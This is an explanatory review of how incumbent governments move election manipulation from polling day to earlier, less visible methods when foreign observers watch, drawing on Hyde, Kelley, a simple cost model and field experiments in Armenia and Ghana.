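# How incumbent governments moved election manipulation from election day to the months before it

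## Election observation and how an incumbent chooses between methods of manipulation

Electoral manipulation is conduct that gives one side an unfair advantage in an election. The incumbent, meaning the person or party in government that seeks to stay there, has more ways to manipulate an election than its opponents because it directs the police, the public payroll and usually the state broadcaster, and often appoints the people who run the vote. An incumbent commits election-day fraud when it falsifies the vote itself, by stuffing ballot boxes, sending the same people to vote several times or changing the count. It can also use pre-electoral manipulation, which takes place before voting starts, for instance by disqualifying a popular rival or giving its own candidates most of the television news. Some pre-electoral manipulation is legal, but it damages the level playing field, meaning conditions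 in which contestants have comparable access to the ballot, voters, media, money and impartial institutions.

Foreign observation of national elections began on a small scale in the 1960s. By 2006, observers attended more than 80% of the world's elections (Hyde 2011, *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*). That same year, Calingaert (2006) wrote in *Election Rigging and How to Fight It* that authoritarian governments often applied their increasingly sophisticated methods of manipulation before polling stations opened. The two developments may be connected, because observers see most on election day, which gives a government that means to cheat a reason to do it at another time.

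### The electoral cycle and the menu of manipulation

An incumbent can interfere at any stage of the election cycle, which runs for years. Legislators write the electoral law, officials register voters, parties nominate candidates, and the campaign follows. Then people vote, officials count the ballots, and courts or commissions settle disputes.

The best-known list of ways to manipulate elections is the "menu of manipulation" in Schedler's *Elections Without Democracy* (2002). Schedler identified seven conditions an election must meet to give citizens a real choice. The offices at stake must carry power. Parties and candidates must be free to form and stand, and voters must be free to learn about them. All adult citizens must have the vote and be able to cast it without threats or bribes. Officials must count the votes honestly and weigh them equally, and the winners must be able to take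 office and serve out their terms. Schedler compared these conditions to links in a chain and listed the tactics that break each one. The table shows where the main tactics fall in the electoral cycle.

| Stage of the cycle | What an incumbent can do | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral law | Draw districts or seat formulas in its own favour; keep the top offices out of the election | Equal weight of votes; offices with power |
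| Voter registration | Strike names off the roll or add false ones; demand documents that some groups lack | Votes for all adults; honest count |
| Candidacy | Ban parties, disqualify rivals, split the opposition | Freedom to form and stand |
| Campaign | Dominate the media, spend public money, break up rallies, buy or threaten voters | Freedom to learn; voting without pressure |
| Voting | Stuff ballot boxes, organise multiple voting, intimidate people at the polls | Voting without pressure; honest count |
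| Count | Change the totals | Honest count |
| Disputes and handover | Dismiss valid complaints; stop the winner from taking office | Winners who can govern |

The chain groups methods of manipulation by the condition of democratic choice they violate, not by when they happen. Gerrymandering, the drawing of district lines for advantage, belongs to the same link as ballot stuffing because both make some votes count for more than others, although years may separate them. Schedler also insisted that a gross violation of any one condition makes the whole election undemocratic, just as multiplying by zero makes a product zero. An incumbent therefore does not have to break every link, and an outsider who protects one leaves the other six unprotected.

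Incumbents may therefore substitute one tactic for another. Schedler reasoned that if all the links serve the incumbent equally well, use of some tactics should rise as use of others falls, like the pipes of an organ. Schedler's only example was Mexico. In the early 1980s its long-ruling party, the PRI, used electoral fraud to stop the opposition from gaining ground. As reforms cleaned up the voting, the party relied on its privileged access to state resources and the media. Once the media had opened up as well, local bosses fell back on intimidating voters and buying votes, mostly without effect. These changes fit the idea of substitution, but they did not move steadily toward methods used earlier in the election cycle, and Schedler did not know whether the same pattern held in other countries.

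### What observers do and why governments invite them

An election observation mission is a team invited to assess an election against published standards. It usually combines legal, media and election experts with long-term observers, who work around the country for weeks or months before the vote, and a much larger number of short-term observers, who arrive for election day and the count. Many missions are sent by intergovernmental bodies, such as the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), which observes elections in the 57 states of the OSCE, a security organisation. The European Union and the Organization of American States also send missions, as do private organisations such as the Carter Center in Atlanta. Citizens' groups often observe their own country's elections alongside the foreign missions. Observers cannot correct or annul an election. They publish findings,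 which matter to the extent that voters, donors and other governments rely on them. Some groups, known as low-quality monitors, lack the independence or the method to detect manipulation. They tend to approve flawed elections, and some governments invite them for that reason.

Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus and Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia all invited serious observer missions despite intending to cheat. Hyde explains such invitations as signalling. A government with a democratic reputation can expect more aid, investment and standing abroad, but foreign donors have trouble telling a "true democrat", who will accept defeat, from a "pseudo-democrat", who will cheat when victory is in doubt and refuse to leave after losing. Both types can make promises, so donors learn more from an invitation to observers, which exposes a pseudo-democrat to the risk of public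 condemnation but a true democrat only to some grumbling at home about foreign meddling.

In Hyde's account, neither honest leaders nor cheats invited observers at first. Some leaders who held clean elections then began to do so, and donors learned to treat a favourable report as evidence. After the Cold War, Western governments gave democracy more weight in distributing benefits, so nearly every honest leader had reason to invite observers, and donors came to expect it of them all. Because refusing now identified a government as a cheat, cheats invited observers too, hoping to fool them. They risked losing aid if the observers condemned the election. Hyde cites an estimate that Zimbabwe lost $4 billion in development aid in the year after its widely condemned 2002 election.

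The political scientist Judith Kelley gives more credit for election monitoring to the people and organisations that campaigned for it. Hyde answers that the campaigners came late. The United Nations turned down requests to observe elections in sovereign states from the 1950s until 1990, and governments seeking approval made the first moves. Hyde is more convincing on the early years, though pressure from campaigners and signalling by governments could easily have worked together later. The disagreement makes little difference to the choice between methods of manipulation, because in both accounts the pseudo-democrat has to win an election and satisfy observers at the same time.

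### Four tests of observability

How much trouble observers can make for an incumbent depends on what they can establish about its method of manipulation. Four tests cover most of what matters: whether there is an event an outsider can witness, whether the outsider can attribute it to the incumbent, whether it breaks a clear rule, and whether there is a baseline for measuring its effect. The more of these tests a method meets, the higher its observability. The tests were devised for the comparisons in this report and are not an established scale.

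Falsifying the count is risky for an incumbent for four reasons. It happens at a known time, the officials responsible are on record, it is illegal everywhere, and observers can check the official result against an independent estimate. They make this estimate by collecting results from a random sample of polling stations, which gives the true national result within a stated margin of error. This technique helped to show that Ferdinand Marcos had lost the Philippine election of 1986. However, observers cannot always show that election-day fraud changed the result, even when the fraud is flagrant. In Nigeria in 1999 they saw ballot stuffing and intimidation by more than one party, but the Carter Center reported that it had no systematic evidence that the abuses had changed the overall outcome.

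Methods used before election day tend to fail at least one test, though which one varies. If officials leave an electoral roll out of date, the incumbent may benefit, but observers have no event to witness. If an observer asks about the roll, officials can plead a lack of time and money. Hyde stresses how useful this ambiguity is in countries whose bureaucracies are already known for incompetence, since outsiders cannot tell deliberate neglect from ordinary neglect.

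Attribution was the difficulty in Ukraine in 2004, when somebody poisoned the presidential candidate Viktor Yushchenko. The event was spectacular, yet when Hyde wrote, nobody had traced it to its source, and each side blamed the other. Nicaragua shows how a method can pass every test except the one about rules. Daniel Ortega, who had lost three presidential races, led a successful push to lower the share of the vote that a candidate needed to win from 45% to 35%, and in 2006 took the presidency with 38%. Anyone could see the change, its author and its effect. It was lawful, and reputable missions endorsed the election. (Ortega was out of office at the time, but a sitting government can take the same route more easily.)

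When a government manipulates an election by influencing how people think or feel, the hardest thing to establish is how people would have behaved otherwise. Before the 2006 election in Belarus, Lukashenko publicly threatened to break the necks of anyone who joined a post-election revolt. The source of the threat was clear, but an observer who meets a silent voter cannot tell fear from indifference, and nobody has a record of how many people would have spoken up or stood for office without the threat.

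Hyde concludes that, in general, manipulation becomes harder to detect and condemn as it moves away from the casting and counting of votes. The tests explain why, but they also show that timing is only a rough guide. Jailing the main challenger six months before the vote is easy to observe, while some vote buying on election day is nearly invisible. In carousel or chain voting, for example, a buyer obtains a blank ballot, marks it and gives it to a voter. The voter puts it in the box, brings out the blank ballot received at the polling station and exchanges it for money. The buyer then marks that ballot for the next voter. An observer inside the station sees only people voting in the normal way.

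### A worked example of the choice

A small model illustrates what can happen when observers make one method of manipulation less attractive to an incumbent without affecting the other. The numbers in it are chosen for convenience and are not estimates.

Suppose that an incumbent needs V = 10 percentage points of unfair advantage to be sure of winning. It can get them from f points of election-day fraud and p points of pre-electoral manipulation, so that f + p = 10. Its total cost is

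(c_f f² + c_p p²)/2

where c_f and c_p say how expensive each method is. Cost here covers money, effort and the risk of exposure. The squares mean that each further point is harder to get than the one before it. The first point of fraud may come from a few loyal precincts, while the tenth requires many more officials, some of whom may talk. One more point of fraud costs about c_f f, and one more point of pre-electoral manipulation about c_p p. If either figure is lower than the other, the incumbent saves by shifting some of the work to the cheaper method, and it stops shifting when c_f f = c_p p.

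When both unit costs are 1, the incumbent gets 5 points from each method, at a total cost of 25. If observers triple the unit cost of fraud, c_f, the incumbent cuts fraud to 2.5 points and raises pre-electoral manipulation to 7.5, and the total cost rises to 37.5. The first two rows of the table show these cases, and the rows below them show some variations.

| Situation | Fraud f | Pre-electoral p | Total | Cost |
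|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of 10, no observers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Target of 10, observers triple c_f | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 37.5 |
| Target of 10, observers triple both unit costs | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| No target, each point worth 5, no observers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| No target, each point worth 5, observers triple c_f | 1.7 | 5 | 6.7 | 16.7 |

The total amount of manipulation is unchanged in the second row, so somebody who measured only election-day fraud would wrongly conclude that observers had cut cheating by half. This is called displacement, which means that manipulation moves to another place, time or method because someone is watching the original one. Displacement is expected when an incumbent has a fixed target, because points lost in one way have to come from another.

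Observation can also deter the same incumbent, meaning that it reduces the total amount of manipulation. Whether it does depends on how much the incumbent values office. At a value of 30, manipulation is worthwhile when it costs 25 but not when it costs 37.5, so the incumbent risks a clean election instead. But even if observers made election-day fraud impossible, the incumbent could still get all 10 points by pre-electoral means at a cost of 50. Observing polling stations therefore cannot deter a leader who values office at more than 50, and a leader who fears prison after leaving power may value it very highly. If observers triple both unit costs, the total cost rises to 75 and the incumbent has no reason to switch methods, which is the argument for observing the whole electoral cycle, as far as the four tests allow it.

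Observers do not displace fraud into pre-electoral manipulation if the incumbent has no target and values every extra point at a constant amount B, however many points it already has. The incumbent then uses each method until the cost of one more point equals B, which gives f = B/c_f and p = B/c_p. Because the cost of fraud does not appear in the second formula, tripling c_f cuts fraud to a third of its former level but leaves pre-electoral manipulation unchanged.

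A party facing a tight race has something like a target, but some governments cheat in elections that they would win anyway. Harvey's *The Machinery of Manipulation* builds on earlier work which found that a rigged election can display an incumbent's strength to its rivals and its own officials. A leader who wants a crushing margin for this purpose is nearer to the case with no target, at least until the margin becomes embarrassingly large. In an intermediate case, an incumbent that can spend no more than 25 in total would respond to the tripling of c_f with about 2 points of fraud and 6.1 of pre-electoral manipulation. Some of the manipulation has moved and some has disappeared, and an outsider would have to measure both methods to find that out.

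The example starts with equal unit costs, but Hyde assumes that well-hidden methods cost more because concealment takes more skill and effort than changing a vote total. If the unit cost of pre-electoral manipulation (c_p) is 2 and that of fraud (c_f) is 1, the incumbent starts with 6.7 points of fraud and 3.3 of pre-electoral manipulation. After observers triple c_f, the mix becomes 4 points of fraud and 6 of pre-electoral manipulation. The incumbent still shifts away from fraud, but starts out relying on it more than it would with equal costs. Hyde's assumption seems weakest for a party that already controls parliament, because it can easily change a law.

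The two methods may also rely on the same institution. An incumbent that has packed the electoral commission can use it both to disqualify candidates and to falsify the count. If observers make falsifying the count too risky, the incumbent has less reason to pack the commission, and disqualifications might fall along with fraud. Displacement requires methods that can substitute for each other, and not every pair can.

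An incumbent has to choose most pre-electoral methods before it knows how many percentage points it needs to gain, while fraud in the count can wait until the votes are in. In Côte d'Ivoire in 2000, the Supreme Court barred 14 of the 19 people who wanted to run for president, but the military ruler, Robert Guei, still lost to one of the few remaining challengers, who won 59% of the vote. Manipulating earlier leaves an incumbent less able to correct a mistake, so even a closely watched one has a reason to keep some election-day fraud in reserve.

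### Protest as a second cost

An incumbent has to fear its own citizens' reaction as well as foreign disapproval. A body of theory explains why fraud in particular might lead citizens to protest.

Tucker's *Enough! Electoral Fraud, Collective Action Problems, and Post-Communist Colored Revolutions* examines the uprisings that removed governments in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. All of them followed national elections that the opposition and many others believed to be fraudulent. People in these countries had put up with corrupt and abusive officials for years. Tucker argues that they ordinarily face a collective action problem, because a person who resists alone runs a high risk and has almost no chance of changing anything. Most people therefore stay at home even if nearly everyone would like the government gone. A stolen election eases this problem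 in two ways. Everyone is wronged at the same time, so each person can expect others to protest, and protesting in a large group is safer. The possible gain also becomes large and immediate, because reversing the fraud would remove the government. This second effect requires fraud big enough to have decided the result.

In Serbia, an independent count gave the opposition a baseline for challenging the official result. The official count gave the opposition candidate, Vojislav Koštunica, 48.2%, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a second round. A count by the opposition's 25,000 monitors put him on 55% and the incumbent, Milošević, on 35%. Within days, more than 200,000 people were on the streets of Belgrade. Over half a million marched on 5 October, and Milošević resigned the next day. In Ukraine, non-partisan exit polls provided the baseline. They showed Yushchenko nine points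 ahead in a run-off that the official count awarded to his rival by three.

Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013) turned the idea into a formal model in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*. The announced result e is the sum of the incumbent's average popularity ω, the amount of fraud x, and random noise. Citizens know their own opinion of the government and use the result to estimate everyone else's. Joining a protest carries a fixed burden, such as lost wages or a day in the cold, and a further burden that shrinks as the crowd grows. A citizen therefore protests when their dislike of the government passes a threshold that depends on the result. The incumbent weighs the protest it expects against the value of leaving office quietly.

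If citizens know the amount of fraud, x, they can subtract it from the official vote share. In a more realistic version of the model, they don't know x but receive a public signal about it, such as a report from the media or observers. When the signal indicates a lot of fraud, citizens become more willing to protest, because the same vote share now suggests a less popular government. An observer's report can therefore make protest more likely even if no foreign donor reads it.

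Visible fraud thus also carries a risk of protest. In the worked example, if that risk raised c_f from 3 to 4, the incumbent would reduce fraud to 2 points and increase pre-electoral manipulation to 8, at a total cost of 40. Pre-electoral methods can avoid much of this danger. Propaganda that persuades people raises ω itself, so there is nothing to subtract. Disqualifying a candidate leaves no stolen votes for a crowd to demand back. Higashijima argues in *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box* that blatant rigging also destroys some of what a ruler hopes to gain by holding an election, and that rulers who can win support by distributing money have less need for fraud.

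Post-election protest is uncommon, which is awkward for the theory. Harvey (2023) counted 647 elections in non-democracies between 1990 and 2012 and found protests after only 143 of them, a little over a fifth. Szakonyi, in *How Incumbents Hide Behind the Law to Subvert Elections*, cites more recent upheavals, including the fall of governments in Bolivia and Kyrgyzstan and the 2020 protests that nearly ended Lukashenko's rule. The frequencies alone would not worry a government much, but they do not refute the theory, because governments that expected an uprising may have avoided the kind of fraud that would cause it. Still, a list of famous revolutions is poor evidence of how much the risk of protest influences a typical incumbent.

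Visibility may not fully explain which method an incumbent chooses. Using data from 108 countries between 1980 and 2004, Harvey and Mukherjee (2018), in *Methods of Election Manipulation and the Likelihood of Post-Election Protest*, found that protest was more likely after administrative fraud, which takes relatively few resources, but not after voter intimidation or extra-legal mobilisation, which take more. They attribute the difference to what each method reveals about the government. Only an organisation with people and money in every district can intimidate voters on a large scale, so the opposition can infer from widespread intimidation that resistance would be dangerous. If they are right, an incumbent may choose a visible method because people will see it. The risk of protest then comes mainly from fraud that makes the government look weak, and a strong government has less reason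 to switch to less visible methods.

Luo and Rozenas (2018), in *Strategies of Election Rigging*, model the trade-off between manipulating the process before the vote and falsifying the returns afterwards, including the risk of post-election conflict. In their model, being able to falsify results without exposure raises that risk, even if the incumbent never does so, while being able to manipulate the process beforehand lowers it. When an incumbent can replace one method with the other, restricting either has a drawback. Limiting manipulation before the vote makes conflict more likely but may make it easier for voters to remove a bad government. Making false counts harder to hide, which is what observers at polling stations do best, makes peace more likely but weakens accountability.

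## Evidence that observed governments shift to earlier, less visible methods

Observation displaces fraud into pre-electoral manipulation only if observers make election-day fraud harder in the places they visit and incumbents then recover part of what they lose by other means. The evidence for the first condition is good because researchers can compare polling stations within a single election. To test the second, they usually have to compare whole countries, and that evidence is weaker and disputed.

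### Fraud at observed polling stations

Armenia's president, Robert Kocharian, stood for re-election in February 2003, in an election with ballot stuffing, carousel voting and open intimidation. ODIHR sent 233 observers. Its staff, who knew little about the polling stations except their locations, gave each team a list that spread the teams across the country without overlaps. Hyde therefore treats the visits as a natural experiment, in which the visited and unvisited stations should be alike on average even though no researcher assigned the visits. If observers had made no difference, Kocharian would have done equally well in both groups.

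In the first round, Kocharian averaged 54.2% at the roughly 1,000 stations that observers did not visit and 48.3% at the 750 or so that they did. In the second round, two weeks later, the gap between observed and unobserved stations was about 2 points. A first-round visit also seems to have lowered his second-round share by about 4 points at stations that observers did not visit again, perhaps because officials expected them to return.

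These effects are large given how briefly observers stay at each station. Kocharian's official first-round total was 49.48%, about half a point short of outright victory. Observers reached some 42% of stations, so a 5.9-point gap at those stations amounts to roughly 2.5 points nationally, and Hyde concludes that their presence may have caused the run-off.

The gap shrank only from 5.9 to 5.5 points when Hyde allowed for whether a station was urban and whether it was near Nagorno-Karabakh, Kocharian's home region. These adjustments matter because observers visited 70% of stations in the capital, Yerevan, but only 26% in the region of Shirak, and Kocharian may have been less popular in the capital. First-round results also did not predict which stations observers visited in the second round, though they might have if the staff had been choosing suspicious places.

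Hyde got a different result in Indonesia, where the Carter Center sent observers to randomly selected villages for the 2004 presidential run-off. The incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, gained about 446 votes in each village that observers visited, an increase of 32%, and her opponent's vote did not change significantly. The election was largely clean. Hyde's best guess is that officials who expected observers to come back kept their polling stations open until the legal closing time, which gave Megawati's less eager supporters time to vote. Observers can change vote totals without preventing fraud, so the Armenian figures count as evidence of deterred fraud partly because other sources had already documented fraud there.

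More important for displacement, the Armenian gap also cannot show whether fraud disappeared or moved from observed to unobserved stations, because it simply compares the two groups. Suppose party workers plan to add 3 points to the incumbent's share at each of two otherwise identical stations. If observers stop them at one station and they add those 3 points at the other instead, the stations differ by 6 points, but the incumbent has lost nothing.

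### Displacement from one place to another

Two experiments in Ghana distinguished between deterring irregularities and displacing them. In *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, Ichino and Schündeln studied voter registration before the 2008 election. Zimmerman and Young explain in *Spillover Effects of Observers in Ghana* that a party that inflates the electoral roll can later have its supporters vote more than once, and that an unexpectedly large increase in registration is a sign of an inflated roll.

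Ichino and Schündeln randomly chose which constituencies would receive domestic observers, and then which electoral areas within those constituencies the observers would visit. Party agents could move from a visited area to a neighbouring one, so the baseline was the constituencies without any observers rather than the neighbouring areas.

Registration grew less in constituencies with observers than in those without, which indicates that observers deterred some false registrations. Within the observed constituencies, the increase was about one-sixth smaller in the areas that observers visited than in the others. However, observers appear to have displaced some false registrations to nearby areas rather than preventing them. Registration growth is an indirect measure of fraud because it also includes honest new voters, but random assignment should spread those evenly across the groups.

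Since registration takes place before the vote, the experiment also shows that observers can deter a form of pre-election manipulation. Manipulation of registration is easier to observe than most other pre-election manipulation because registration centres, like polling stations, have a known location and timetable and officials on duty.

The other experiment covered Ghana's 2012 election. In *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2017) worked with the country's largest domestic observer group in 60 constituencies. They randomly assigned each constituency to have observers at 30%, 50% or 80% of its sampled polling stations, and each sample contained three in ten of the constituency's stations. Ghana had a history of suspicious results, and Hanson, in *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, mentions reports of turnout above 100%.

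Observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they monitored. In areas that one party dominated, it moved fraud to stations without observers, while in competitive areas party activists moved violence to such stations instead. Asunka and colleagues attribute the difference to organisation. Moving fraud at short notice requires reliable people at many polling stations, which a party has in its strongholds, while sending a few thugs to a nearby station requires much less organisation.

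In an early analysis of the 2012 data, unobserved stations near observed ones were 75% more likely to have fraud than those with no observers nearby, mostly in the strongholds of the two main parties. According to a summary of the project on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, machines that checked voters' identity were more than twice as likely to break down where no observer was present, and more fraud occurred where the machines failed.

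The Ghanaian experiments are the best evidence of displacement because the researchers controlled where observers went. But the experiments cover only a narrow kind of displacement. In 2012, both main parties moved fraud to other polling stations on the same day. A party that can redirect its agents within hours might also be able to redirect its efforts over years, but experiments of this kind cannot show that it does. When a government responds to observers by taking over a television network, it affects the whole country, so researchers have no unaffected constituencies to compare.

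### Displacement to other methods and earlier times

Beaulieu and Hyde (2009) used opposition boycotts as an indirect sign that governments had shifted to less visible manipulation. In a passage that Good Authority quotes, they reasoned that governments manipulate elections strategically to avoid international criticism, and that the opposition has most to lose from an election that is both manipulated and internationally certified. If so, observers should make boycotts more common. Yale Alumni Magazine's *In search of fair elections* gives their results for 453 elections in 107 countries between 1990 and 2002. Observers were present at 63% of the boycotted elections, and a boycott was 19% more likely if an election had observers.

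Even if observers did cause these boycotts, displacement may not be the reason. Hyde also suggested that observers give the opposition an audience, which makes a boycott a more effective protest whatever methods the government uses.

Kelley (2011), in *Do International Election Monitors Increase or Decrease Opposition Boycotts?*, doubts that observers cause boycotts at all. The opposition boycotted 123 of the 1,111 multiparty elections in Kelley's data, which cover 1975 to 2004. The raw pattern was the same, with boycotts more than twice as common when observers were present. But observers tend to go to countries in the middle of the democratic scale, where elections are bad enough to boycott and the government is tolerant enough to allow it. Kelley therefore used matching, which compares observed elections with unobserved ones that were similar in other respects, including earlier boycotts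 and the amount of cheating, violence and legal trouble before the vote. In the matched elections, boycotts were less likely when reputable observers were present, and observers from other organisations had no clear effect.

That result fits poorly with Beaulieu and Hyde's argument. A cheating government has reason to fool only reputable observers, since the others will approve the election anyway. The opposition should therefore fear a false endorsement most when reputable observers come, yet it boycotted less when they did. Opposition parties apparently expected such observers to help them, although they may have been wrong.

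Public spending is another possible substitute for fraud. Hyde and O'Mahony (2010) argue that when international scrutiny makes fraud harder, governments often cut taxes or hand out benefits shortly before a vote. These measures are less certain to work than fraud, but they are legal. Their study of 94 countries compared governments that owed money to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its borrowers' budgets, with those that did not. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Double-teaming the election cheats* reports that the government balance fell by an average of 0.4% around elections in countries with IMF loans and by twice as much in the others.

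The individual cases are more mixed than the averages. Hungary's government kept to an austere IMF agreement before the 1994 election and lost. Before the 2002 election, another Hungarian government doubled the deficit against the Fund's advice and also lost. In 1996, Zambia's government followed its IMF agreement scrupulously and instead committed direct election fraud in defiance of the observers. The difference in budgets shows how governments behave when their spending is monitored, but it doesn't measure how much more they spend because their elections are observed. Countries that need IMF loans may also have less money to hand out.

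Politicians can also shift violence to the period before election day. Daxecker (2014), in *All Quiet on Election Day?*, argues that observers have deterred many politicians from violence and manipulation on election day, and that these politicians intimidate people beforehand instead. Daxecker found more pre-election violence in African elections between 1990 and 2009 where international observers were present. This result is hard to interpret because organisations decide months in advance where to send observers, and signs of trouble are one reason to send them. Observers may therefore have gone where violence was already likely.

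An earlier study by Daxecker suggests why a government might want to cheat before election day. It covered 189 African elections from 1997 to 2009. According to a summary in The Society Pages, violence after a fraudulent election was more likely if international observers had been present. This fits the argument that an observer's report can help citizens act together against election-day fraud.

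Simpser and Donno (2012) studied 944 elections between 1990 and 2007 and found, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*, that high-quality monitoring was followed by declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom. They believe that many of the methods governments adopt to escape observers' criticism do more lasting harm than ballot stuffing. A government that takes control of the press and the civil service, for example, weakens institutions that people also need between elections.

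After ODIHR condemned Armenia's 2003 presidential election, the government secured biased media coverage and pressed public employees to campaign for it. Pro-government parties won the 2007 parliamentary election, which observers judged acceptable. This sequence is consistent with a shift to earlier, less visible manipulation, but the comparison is imperfect because the incumbent's own job was at stake in the presidential election.

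Observers do not choose elections at random, so Simpser and Donno used an instrument, something that affects whether an election has observers but does not otherwise affect the outcome. According to Roussias and Ruiz-Rufino (2018), in *Tying Incumbents' Hands*, the instrument was how common monitoring had recently been in the same region. A government whose neighbours have all invited observers is under more pressure to do so itself. However, more observers may also be going to a region because its politics are deteriorating, in which case governance would have declined even without them.

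Another problem is that measures of the rule of law or media freedom usually depend on somebody's judgement. A detailed observer report about biased television could therefore lower a country's score by drawing attention to bias that was already there. Simpser and Donno found a worrying association, but it could arise without any change in the government's behaviour.

### Evidence that observed elections become more competitive

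If incumbents could fully replace election-day fraud with earlier methods, they should do just as well when observers are present. Roussias and Ruiz-Rufino tested this with 580 elections in 108 countries between 1976 and 2009, excluding established democracies. They measured the incumbent's lead over the largest opposition party and whether the opposition took power. In the less established democracies, observers made no difference to the incumbent's lead. In autocracies, the lead was about 50 points without observers and 28 points with them.

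The table gives their estimates for autocracies. The simple comparison is between elections in the same country, controlling for factors such as income and the previous margin. Matching compares observed elections with similar unobserved ones. The last two rows use instruments: whether the election was held after 1989, when inviting observers became normal, and how common observation had been in the region over the previous two years.

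| Method | Change in incumbent's lead (percentage points) | Change in chance of opposition victory (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | −22 | +13 |
| Matching | −22 | +7 (could be chance) |
| Instrument: after 1989 | −63 | +54 |
| Instrument: regional observation | −67 | +56 |

The first two rows give similar estimates for the incumbent's lead, which is encouraging, but the instruments are less convincing. A fall of 63 points would turn the average lead of 50 points into a defeat, which is not what happens in observed autocracies. The end of the Cold War probably also affected autocratic elections in ways unrelated to observers, for instance by depriving some governments of a foreign patron. The evidence on opposition victories is weaker still, since the matched estimate is small and could easily be due to chance.

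A smaller lead is therefore the more credible finding, and it is evidence against complete displacement. But it need not mean that voters can now remove a government. An incumbent that once announced 95% of the vote to frighten its opponents might settle for 65% when foreigners are watching, because 65% is less embarrassing and still safe. Togo's ruling party took 96.5% of the vote in 1993 and at times fell below 60% in later elections, yet it stayed in power. Observers attended the 1993 election as well as the later ones, so their presence cannot explain the decline.

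*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Kelley 2012) found mixed results in a larger set of 1,324 national elections from 1975 to 2004, about a third of which had observers. Kelley classed an observer organisation as high-quality if it had criticised at least half of the highly problematic elections it attended. The next table leaves out single-party states, countries already rated free and some special cases such as elections after coups.

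| Observers present | Elections of acceptable quality | Elections in which power changed hands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 12% |
| Low-quality only | 49% | 15% |
| High-quality | 61% | 35% |

These are raw percentages, and the best observers may have gone to elections with better prospects. But if willingness to invite foreigners alone explained the improvement, elections with low-quality observers would probably have improved too, and those observers had almost no effect. Kelley found that observers help most where a transition is already under way, citizens want reform and foreign governments are prepared to use their influence. They help least in violent countries, under winner-take-all systems and where leaders do not intend to give up power. More than half of the observed elections still had moderate or serious problems.

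Observers may deter manipulation in some countries and displace it in others, depending on how much the leader values office. An average across these countries would show some improvement but hide the cases of displacement, which may be the ones where citizens most need protection.

### Did observers cause the shift?

Hyde uses hundreds of observer reports and case studies to describe many governments that adapted to observers. Hyde relies on examples because strategic manipulation is hard to test statistically. The examples can show that governments sometimes shift methods, but finding out whether they do so often, and whether observers are the cause, requires comparisons that can mislead in several ways.

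The most obvious difficulty is that observers are not assigned to elections at random. They go to troubled elections, which makes them look harmful, but the worst cheats may not invite them, which makes them look helpful. Because these biases work in opposite directions, a researcher cannot assume that the true effect is larger or smaller than the raw figures suggest. Matching removes only recorded differences between elections. It cannot account for a private poll showing a president that defeat is likely, which might influence both whether the president cheats and whether observers are invited.

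Better reporting can also make early manipulation seem to increase when it hasn't. Suppose governments interfere with the media before 50 elections in each of two decades. If observers notice a fifth of the cases in the first decade and three-fifths in the second, the recorded number rises from 10 to 30 although the actual number stays at 50. Observers have widened their attention over time, partly because they suspected that governments were shifting to earlier methods. *Bias in the eye of beholder?* (Mochtak, Drnovsky and Lesschaeve, 2022) found that 25 years of OSCE reports agree fairly well with the views of independent experts. This is some evidence against political bias, but observers and experts could both have become more alert to the same early methods during those years.

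Kelley avoided relying on observers' own reports by using the US State Department's annual human rights reports, which cover elections with and without observers. Nearly 27% of 419 observed elections had major cheating before the vote, on election day or both. This counts against substitution, because gross cheating should have become rare in observed elections if governments were abandoning the methods that observers condemn.

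Kelley also examined ambiguous irregularities, such as a faulty electoral roll, which may or may not be deliberate. If governments were substituting these for gross cheating, they should be more common where gross cheating is less common. Yet two-thirds of the elections with major administrative irregularities also had major gross cheating. When a country reduced gross cheating from one election to the next, administrative problems usually stayed at the same level or improved, and this pattern differed little between observed and unobserved elections. Kelley looked specifically for a shift from election day to the period before it and found no sign that observers had caused one.

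This is the most direct evidence against the shift, but it has weaknesses. The State Department's reports are probably more thorough about some countries than others, and embassy staff read what observers write. The scores run only from 0 to 3, so a government could change its methods considerably without changing its score. Fully hidden methods would not appear in the reports at all, as Kelley acknowledges.

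The finding that election-day fraud and earlier manipulation tend to occur together is also weaker evidence against displacement than it first appears. An incumbent that needs an unfair advantage of 20 points will use more of every method than one that needs 4, even if observers have made fraud riskier for both. Across many elections, the two kinds of manipulation would therefore rise and fall together even if each incumbent had moved part of its effort to an earlier stage. Comparing successive elections in the same country reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an incumbent's need for unfair advantage also changes between elections.

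Kelley's results do fit a different account, in which governments add new methods to the old ones. A ruling party might acquire a television network to control the news all year round, while continuing to stuff ballot boxes in remote districts. Anyone who saw only the network might mistake this for displacement, when total manipulation has risen. To tell addition from displacement, a researcher has to show that fraud fell, that another method grew, and that neither change would have happened without observers. The Ghanaian studies come close to this for movement between places, but no study has done so for a national government's move from fraud to pre-electoral manipulation.

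Most of the cross-national evidence is also old. The main studies end between 2002 and 2009, and observation has changed since then. *Zombies Ahead* (Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) reports that the number of organisations doing high-quality monitoring has levelled off while the number of low-quality monitors keeps growing. A government that can invite many friendly missions alongside a critical one may feel less pressure to hide its fraud than the earlier studies suggest.

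### Has the global mix of methods changed?

Governments might have moved toward earlier methods for reasons other than observers. The best source for such trends is the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), in which country experts give separate scores each year for vote buying, intimidation, voting irregularities and media bias. In principle, the data could show whether the mix of methods has changed. V-Dem's reports in recent years have found that freedom of expression is worsening in more countries than the conduct of elections is. That is consistent with a shift to earlier methods, although governments also censor the press for reasons unrelated to the next election.

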